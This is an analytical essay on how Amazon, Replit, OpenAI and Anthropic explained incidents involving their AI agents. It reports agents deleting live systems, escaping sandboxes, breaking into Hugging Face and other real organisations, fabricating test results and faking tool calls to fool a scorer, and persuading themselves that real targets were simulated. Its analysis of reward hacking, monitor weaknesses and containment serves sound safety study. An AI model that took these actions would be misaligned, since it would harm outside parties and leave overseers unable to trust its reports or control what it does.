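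According to The Decoder, employees had also told the newspaper about a second disruption, involving the AI coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which part of the company was affected, not whether the incident happened. Someone who read only Amazon's post could easily conclude that the newspaper had invented the incident.

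TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the most important claim, that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon never published its internal postmortem, so the public evidence for the deletion comes mainly from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's main argument is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true as far as the permission is concerned, because AWS checks whether the role allows a command, not who or what wrote it. The same was true of the token in the PocketOS case.

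However, this explains only why the deletion was possible. A script deletes an environment because somebody wrote a delete command into it, and an engineer has to decide to type one. According to the Financial Times, the engineers gave Kiro a problem and Kiro came up with deletion as the solution, a choice that Amazon's argument doesn't explain.

It also leaves out how often engineers and agents would each make the error. Amazon has published no real rates, but suppose for illustration that engineers with this role wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and that an agent does so once in 1,000. Either could cause the outage, but a team that handles 10,000 tasks a year and gives 80% of them to the agent should expect about eight wrongful deletions a year, compared with one if engineers did every task. If the two rates were equal, Amazon could fairly call the AI's involvement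 a coincidence.

The agent's choice may not have been unusual. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, describes it in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, AWS's software for building environments from a template. Engineers routinely rebuild test environments this way. If Kiro mistook a live system for a test one, it made a capability error. If it had information showing that customers were using the system and went ahead anyway, that would suggest a disposition to put finishing the task first. Amazon could investigate this by checking Kiro's logs and rerunning the agent from the same starting point, but it has not said whether it tried.

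Broad permissions also do not explain why Kiro's authorization request did not prevent the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", and that the person involved had "broader permissions than expected". These are separate controls. The role determines which commands AWS will accept. An overly broad role does not turn off Kiro's authorization request, which gives a person the chance to stop a command before it runs.

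The deletion therefore has three possible explanations, and Amazon has not said which is correct. If someone approved the deletion, that was a user error in the ordinary sense. If someone had told Kiro not to ask, that was an operational failure, and the newspaper's sources suggest this is what happened. Gizmodo reports that the engineers treated Kiro as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions and no need for approval. If the request for approval failed to appear, the product was at fault.

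It isn't clear who the "user" was. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role, and might reasonably have assumed that its limits were correct. Both people presumably worked for Amazon, so blaming the user keeps responsibility within the company but shifts it away from a product the company sells.

### The case for blaming permissions

Amazon can reasonably reply that it doesn't need to know why an agent chose deletion to prevent the next one. An agent without permission to delete a system can't delete it, whether the cause would have been confusion, bad luck or a disposition. Training and instructions only make a harmful action less likely. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes continued its attack after investigators had forbidden it. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

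Amazon's fix, which follows this reasoning, was to require peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second person's check can catch mistakes by engineers as well as by agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production anyway, "AI or not". On this view, a rule aimed only at AI would have been worse because people could still have made the same mistakes without review.

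This argument strongly supports the remedy but gives less support to the words "not AI", because a control can prevent a failure even if its absence wasn't the only thing that went wrong. Amazon could have said that Kiro made a bad choice and that the permissions should have stopped it. Peer review would have been just as sensible a response under that explanation.

Amazon's review rule works only if reviewers pay attention. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Quinn objects that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do the reviewing. The rule also doesn't protect customers who buy Kiro, who are still exposed to the agent's tendencies and to their own mistakes in setting permissions.

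Amazon had explained a much larger outage differently a few months earlier. In October 2025, a 15-hour failure at AWS disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. AWS published a detailed chronology, in which systems began failing to connect to one of its databases at 11:48 p.m. and engineers had identified the source by 12:38 a.m. The company blamed a bug in its automation software, even though an engineer working by hand can also break a network record.

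The comparison is not entirely fair, because an outage on that scale warrants a full public report and a problem with a spending tool does not. Quinn writes that AWS normally gives a routine failure a terse entry on its status page. Publishing nothing about Cost Explorer would have been unremarkable, but Amazon published a firm conclusion about the cause and withheld the evidence needed to check it.

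### Bad advice from an AI tool

Amazon gave the same explanation in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. It wrote in response to another Financial Times report that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

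That is hard to accept. The wiki was out of date, the engineer could have checked the advice, and the safeguards were too weak, but the tool's wrong answer also contributed to the incident. The incident also exposes a weakness in the argument from permissions. Limiting what the AI tool could do would not have helped, because a person carried out its advice. Peer review might have helped if the reviewer had known that the wiki was wrong.

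Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed something true but embarrassing. Amazon's count of one AI-related incident doesn't show which, because it covers only one week of outages, while the deleted line covered several months.

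### Replit's deleted database

Replit, a company whose AI agent builds software from plain-language requests, had faced a similar problem in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database on the ninth day, losing records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

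In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that "@Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". He called this "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

Replit could have blamed Lemkin for not separating his live database from the one he used for testing. Developers could already do this but had to set it up themselves, according to a spokesperson's statement preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). SaaStr admits that it never imagined the two were the same database. Replit instead made the separation automatic. In effect, it accepted that an unsafe default was its own design choice, even though a more careful customer could have avoided the danger.

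Denial was also harder for Replit than for Amazon, because Lemkin had posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored him, whereas the evidence against Kiro came from unnamed employees. And blaming the user would have meant blaming a well-known paying customer.

Replit also improved its system for restoring earlier versions, gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation, and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze. The changes don't explain why the agent disregarded eleven warnings, and they give little reason to think it would obey future ones.

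Separating the databases was an improvement, but Replit oversold it. The spokesperson said in July 2025 that the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance", but also told customers to set their own limits on any outside systems they connected. Replit's current documentation describes an older setup that let a copied app, the original and their published versions all use one database. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until June 8, 2026. Before then, an agent editing test data in such an app could presumably have changed live data too.

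Replit's agent can now access live data only through a read-only copy. It can still remove a column from the test database, and that change reaches the live database when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags any change that might destroy data and waits for the user to approve it.

### The agent's false reports

Lemkin complained about the agent's dishonesty even more than about the deletion. Replit's response addresses one of these complaints much better than the other.

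After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because the agent had "destroyed all database versions". This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. That is a plausible capability error, although The Stack found that even Replit's public quick-start guide said a rollback would undo database changes. The false claim also fits ignorance better than concealment, since it made the agent's mistake look worse than it was.

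Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs all day by "creating fake data, fake reports", according to ABC7 News' *CEO of San Francisco tech company apologizes after AI chatbot goes rogue* (2025). Missing documentation can't account for that, because an agent can report a failed test without it. The made-up results made the agent's work look better than it was, which could reflect a disposition to appear successful. But Lemkin's posts come from a single project, and neither he nor Replit has published repeated runs that would test this idea.

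Replit's statements do not explain the fabrications. Its spokesperson described hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce convincing falsehoods, as "an ongoing battle" that involves better prompts and more reliable information. The spokesperson said the "key mitigation" was to confine the agent to a test environment. That protects live data, but the agent can still invent test results there. Tom's Hardware reported the agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

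For customers like Lemkin, who build software without a developer, the agent's reports may be the main way to find out what happened to their data. SaaStr writes that the false claim about restoring the database nearly prevented its recovery.

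## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Replit's agent deleted one customer's database. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first described the attack mainly as a security incident and later attributed it to misalignment.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no contact with the other agents.

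The agents got around both restrictions. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

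Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

### From "cyber incident" to "warning shot"

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Its main lesson was that safety has to keep pace with growing capabilities.

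Capability explains how the agents could break into Hugging Face, but not why they did. OpenAI's word "hyperfocused" partly explains why, because it describes a disposition, though it makes that disposition sound like too much of a good quality. OpenAI also wrote that the models had been looking for information to cheat with, and that the incident showed a need to strengthen their alignment. The company had known of its agents' involvement for about a day, so it was reasonable for its account to lack detail. But it introduced its claim about the models' motive with "All evidence suggests", which was too confident for a preliminary finding, and outside investigators later gave a different motive.

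Some commentators preferred an operational explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists their arguments, including that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails and might have botched the test environment. It replies that these arguments miss the point. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that by July 24 many people were calling the incident a "warning shot". An OpenAI spokesperson partly agreed that day, telling reporters that it marked "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

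On July 28, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack. It wrote that the "pre-release model" it had described a week earlier was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. That was reassuring for customers, but it gives little information about where the behavior came from. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack. The label may also matter to regulators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

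OpenAI published two fuller explanations on August 26. In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company adopted the phrase "warning shot". In the technical report, it attributed the incident to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks in the test, the models' persistence over long tasks, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The two descriptions are in tension, because "warning shot" suggests that more incidents will follow, which would be unlikely if this one was an outlier.

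By September, OpenAI was saying on a web page titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood" the attack primarily as a security issue, but had since learned that the cause was models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### Was it an outlier?

The best evidence for OpenAI's word concerns the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can get. An agent with a solvable task and an ordinary budget would seldom have looked for help.

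But none of the three events in the "confluence" was unusual at OpenAI. The company had trained the prototype specifically to be persistent and to work with other agents. It concedes that it can't ensure every task is solvable in the intended way at the scale of its training. ExploitGym's creators had also said that some of their tasks might be impossible. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

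The events also made one another more likely, because an agent that is stuck on an impossible task and has learned not to give up will look for another way. Even if the events had been independent, the number of agents would have mattered. If each of the three occurred in one run out of ten, all three would coincide in one run out of 1,000, or about 20 runs in a test with 20,000 agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one was enough to start the main message board.

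Agents had behaved similarly before July on two tasks unrelated to hacking, so the behavior was not limited to a test that asks models to hack. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files it couldn't reach, and it tried and failed to get onto the internet through the shared software service. On May 12, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a missing protein file it needed. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

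The behavior was not limited to one prototype. On July 19, agents running a different internal model, with different post-training, used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the service. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's wider review led it to notify dozens of outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company also called one of these cases, involving a German wiki forum, a misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes chief executive Sam Altman telling a journalist in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

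Other companies' models behave similarly. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five advanced models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

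"Outlier" fairly describes how much damage the agents did, since OpenAI has found nothing else as severe from its models, but it doesn't fit their behavior well. Cheating and breaking out of bounds were already familiar by July, and OpenAI's own training had rewarded both.

### How reward hacking becomes a disposition

After the incident, OpenAI searched its records of the training runs behind the prototype. It found that cheating had risen during training and that agents in one run had increasingly probed systems outside their task. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden original, copied the code into its answer and received a positive reward. In the excerpt of its reasoning in OpenAI's blog post, the agent wonders whether this is allowed, then dismisses the doubt with "We just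 need solve. Fine."

The reward reinforced everything that had led to the answer, including the search for a way around the obstacle and the decision to ignore the doubt. Suppose that agents probe their surroundings in a share *p* of their runs and work as intended in the rest. Let *g* be the average reward for probing and *h* the average reward for the intended work. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes *p* in proportion to

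*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − *h*).

On a task that works properly, the intended method might succeed 60% of the time and probing 20%. Then *g* − *h* is −0.4, and training makes probing rarer. On a broken task the intended method never succeeds, so *h* is 0 and *g* − *h* is +0.2. Training then makes probing more common, and would do so even if probing worked only once in a thousand tries.

A model that trains on both kinds of task can learn to tell them apart. It learns to work honestly until it gets stuck and then to look for another way in. This is a disposition, because the same habit will appear whether the model meets a missing file, a broken tool or an impossible hacking problem. Developers could easily overlook it if they tested the model only on tasks it can solve. The pattern fits OpenAI's finding that probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or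 not working.

OpenAI thinks the message board had a similar origin. It trains some models to divide work among several agents using an official communication tool. It believes the models generalized from this and, in rare cases, began to improvise channels when they didn't have the tool. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

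OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the rewarded cheating to see whether the behavior disappears, and its explanations of the goblins and the flattery lacked the same kind of test. It writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". The circumstantial evidence is still good, because OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when agents had an improvised message board and a route to the internet. The prototype therefore had a chance to learn the methods it used in July.

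The disposition was also misaligned. The test's instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. A few declined, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

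Other cases look more like confusion about authority. One agent paused before running unauthorized code, then went ahead because it took another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. This resembles a capability error, since the agent misjudged who was entitled to give it orders.

### A hundredfold reduction

OpenAI emphasizes that its customers use models with protections that were missing from these tests. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI writes that this rate "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and harness from its commercial products.

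If the result holds up, it matters to customers, because it means the surroundings strongly affect whether the tendency shows. But the new prompt and harness, like OpenAI's goblin instruction, may only suppress the disposition.

The size of the reduction is also hard to interpret. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model it tested. It gives a ratio without the underlying rates. If the rate started at 50%, a hundredfold drop would still leave 0.5%, or about 50 compromises in 10,000 runs. "Can drop" might describe the best result instead of a typical one. The prompt and the harness changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The technical report also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

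The agents in July had already disobeyed one clear instruction, to use only the specified flaw. It would be useful to know why a commercial system prompt works so much better. OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't compare it with a commercial one.

### What outside investigators found

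OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior: two employees of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they found gaps in the data and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

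OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. It let the investigators quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except as noted in the published text. METR stands by its findings but admits that it considered future investigations when it made judgment calls about the drafting, since a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing outsiders to investigate.

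The investigators couldn't rerun the prototype under changed conditions because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, read most of them. They found that the model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically.

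The outside investigation's biggest limit was its scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering events from June 26 to July 13. The questions did not address whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training, although METR's general proposal for such investigations includes both. The investigation therefore neither supports nor refutes OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier.

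Within that scope, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their transcripts would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI had given a different motive in July, when it wrote that the models wanted "test solutions" from Hugging Face's database. The agents had little need for solutions, because within four hours they could generate the correct flag for any task, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.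 But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the answers they already had.

METR bases its conclusion partly on the agents' written reasoning, but the order of events is stronger evidence. The agents verified their method for generating flags well before they broke into Hugging Face, and most of the board's activity in between was about making a cheat look legitimate. But some agents hoped to find solutions or useful credentials, so the motives were mixed.

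OpenAI's August documents cover only part of this. In its blog post, OpenAI lists looking up solutions online as a main cause, but explains that many agents kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scorer. In the technical report, OpenAI mentions attempts to trick the evaluator but describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

This difference affects which fix would work. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by restricting access to them, but that would have made no difference to agents that could already produce every flag. Adding a scorer that reads transcripts and rejects cheats might not help either, because the agents already believed that such a scorer existed, and this belief led them to attack it instead of giving up cheating.

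A repair that fits METR's finding has to give a model credit for honestly reporting that a task can't be done, and has to keep the scorer and the logs where the agents can't reach them. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls so that they appeared to have run one command when they had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents seemed to aim their deception at the automated scorer far more often than at people. But anyone who relied on such logs to monitor the agents could have been deceived too.

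### Matching the fixes to the causes

OpenAI promised changes in four areas, and each corresponds to something that went wrong.

| Area | Cause it addresses | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Agents could reach the internet and one another through a shared service | Stronger sandboxes, far less internet access, several independent barriers |
| Monitoring | No system was reading the agents' reasoning during these tests | Automated monitoring of reasoning in training and testing for all tool-using models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level |
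| Training | Rewards reinforced cheating, and agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks | Credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; practice in distrusting unauthorized instructions from other agents |
| Incident response | Staff saw early signs but did not stop the tests | Rules for when to raise an alarm and who can halt a run |

Containment is the quickest measure to put in place, and it works whatever the agents' motives are. But OpenAI had already tried a small version. On July 5 and 6, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the shared service, the company blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. It resumed testing on July 7, and on July 8 agents were back on the internet by a different route and had built a new board. Their quick return suggests that the open routes were not the whole problem. OpenAI's new barriers are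 much more extensive, but they have to hold against models that keep searching for gaps.

Monitoring looks promising because the agents wrote openly about their plans. METR found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked on faking their actions. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the review, so that they would catch this kind of behavior. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident.

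Training is the only one of the four areas that could change the disposition itself. Rewarding a model for stopping would raise *h* on a broken task above zero, so probing would no longer be the better option by default. This has to be done carefully, because a model could learn to call a task broken whenever it is merely hard. OpenAI is also expanding graders that assess how an agent completed a task. These could help, but the agents in July thought they faced something similar. The company has not yet published results showing that the new training works. It paused some of its training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

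The changes to incident response address a human failure. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the team that noticed similar activity in May had not made its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

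A later report suggests that poor communication was not the only problem. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of September 29 reporting that two employees had warned top executives by email months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages, though the employees spoke anonymously. Rules for passing warnings upward help when the right people haven't heard them, but on this account the executives had heard the warning and decided to go ahead.

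## Anthropic's change of diagnosis: from operational failure to misalignment

OpenAI's July 21, 2026 announcement of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On July 23 the company began searching the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

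As in OpenAI's test, each model had to retrieve a hidden flag from a practice system, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Irregular, which builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet when it should have been offline.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped once it recognized the company as real.

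### The argument in July

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

Its argument starts from the prompt, in which Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. They also pursued no goals of their own and only tried to capture the flag, as instructed. On this account, the models acted sensibly on false information that people gave them, so the test environment is what needs fixing.

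The statement about the prompt is true and relevant. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target doesn't prove that a model has left the simulation. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. But a false statement at the start explains only why a model would begin with the wrong belief, not why it would keep that belief despite growing contrary evidence, or carry on after giving it up.

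Both happened, according to the same post. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but never stopped because of this. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal whatever the model believed, but kept its overall conclusion.

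Its point about goals is correct but proves little. OpenAI's agents were also working on their assigned test when they attacked Hugging Face. A model that harms strangers to finish a task acts against its developer's intent even if it has no other goal.

To its credit, Anthropic published the evidence against its diagnosis of operational failure, warned that its understanding might change, and admitted that operational failure and misalignment are hard to separate. But the evidence it already had made the diagnosis doubtful for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also used the diagnosis to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's. It reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data, but left out that the model had deleted a user's account, a harm Anthropic disclosed in September.

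### The same behavior without a misconfiguration

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models with open internet access and with some safety filters disabled. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that the institute reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

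The institute accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was still treating the incident as a testing problem. But these models hadn't reached the internet by accident, so a misconfigured network couldn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project.

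By August 31, Anthropic had changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic called these findings preliminary and listed what it had yet to establish, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

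Anthropic also continued to repair the test setup. It now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), to confirm that every exercise can be solved, and to monitor runs as they happen. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it added monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes.

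### A wider search and a withdrawn diagnosis

Anthropic dropped its July verdict on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the models' behavior to recklessness and "biased reasoning", its new name for motivated reasoning. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a good reason for not having run experiments, but a weaker excuse for the verdict, because Claude's statements included Opus 4.7's remarks that its target was real.

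The July search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting files for METR, the outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

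This is reassuring, but another Claude model's reasoning can mislead a Claude reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search still found the Mythos 5 incident, but it could have missed subtler cases.

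### Rerunning the incidents

To test the July account of what the models believed, Anthropic resampled the first three incidents from chosen points, with edited evidence.

If a false belief had caused Mythos 5's attack, stronger signs that the internet was real should have made the model stop. The researchers added such signs just before it committed to uploading the malicious package. The share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox anyway stayed at about 45%.

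This is strong evidence against the July diagnosis, though it is less clear-cut than it looks. The researchers also asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged this in 17% of reruns with the added evidence and 10% without it, and the margins of error overlap. So the evidence may have changed how the model described its surroundings more than it changed what the model expected to happen. The model's beliefs did matter, but it took an unambiguous statement to stop the attack. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

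In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. Anthropic presents the gap as a measure of bias, but bias does not explain all of it. Unlike the fresh copies, the model in the incident had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, and a sensible person who had read that would also interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

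The change over time is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the original run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and to almost nothing by the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later. Ignorance can't explain this decline, because over the same period Mythos 5 was dealing with real companies' websites and collecting more evidence that they were real.

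Momentum may be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The other two models showed the same pattern. An instruction given at the start of a run that lasts for hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

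Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real, and in 75% of its answers it said that it was authorized to enter the company's system. When the researchers asked who had given that authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Further proof that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice on the system saying that access was prohibited cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read pages. A direct instruction to stay away reduced the share to zero. "Reckless" seems a fair word for the model's mistake about permission, because a single question could correct it and the model raised that question only 1.5% of the time in reruns of key moments.

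The reruns also undermine the most hopeful part of the July post. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the research prototype, stopped without prompting, and saw this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When the researchers reran that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the run that encouraged Anthropic was a lucky one. If the model had the same, independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if whatever kept it going the first time also kept it going later, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

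### Where the operational explanation still holds

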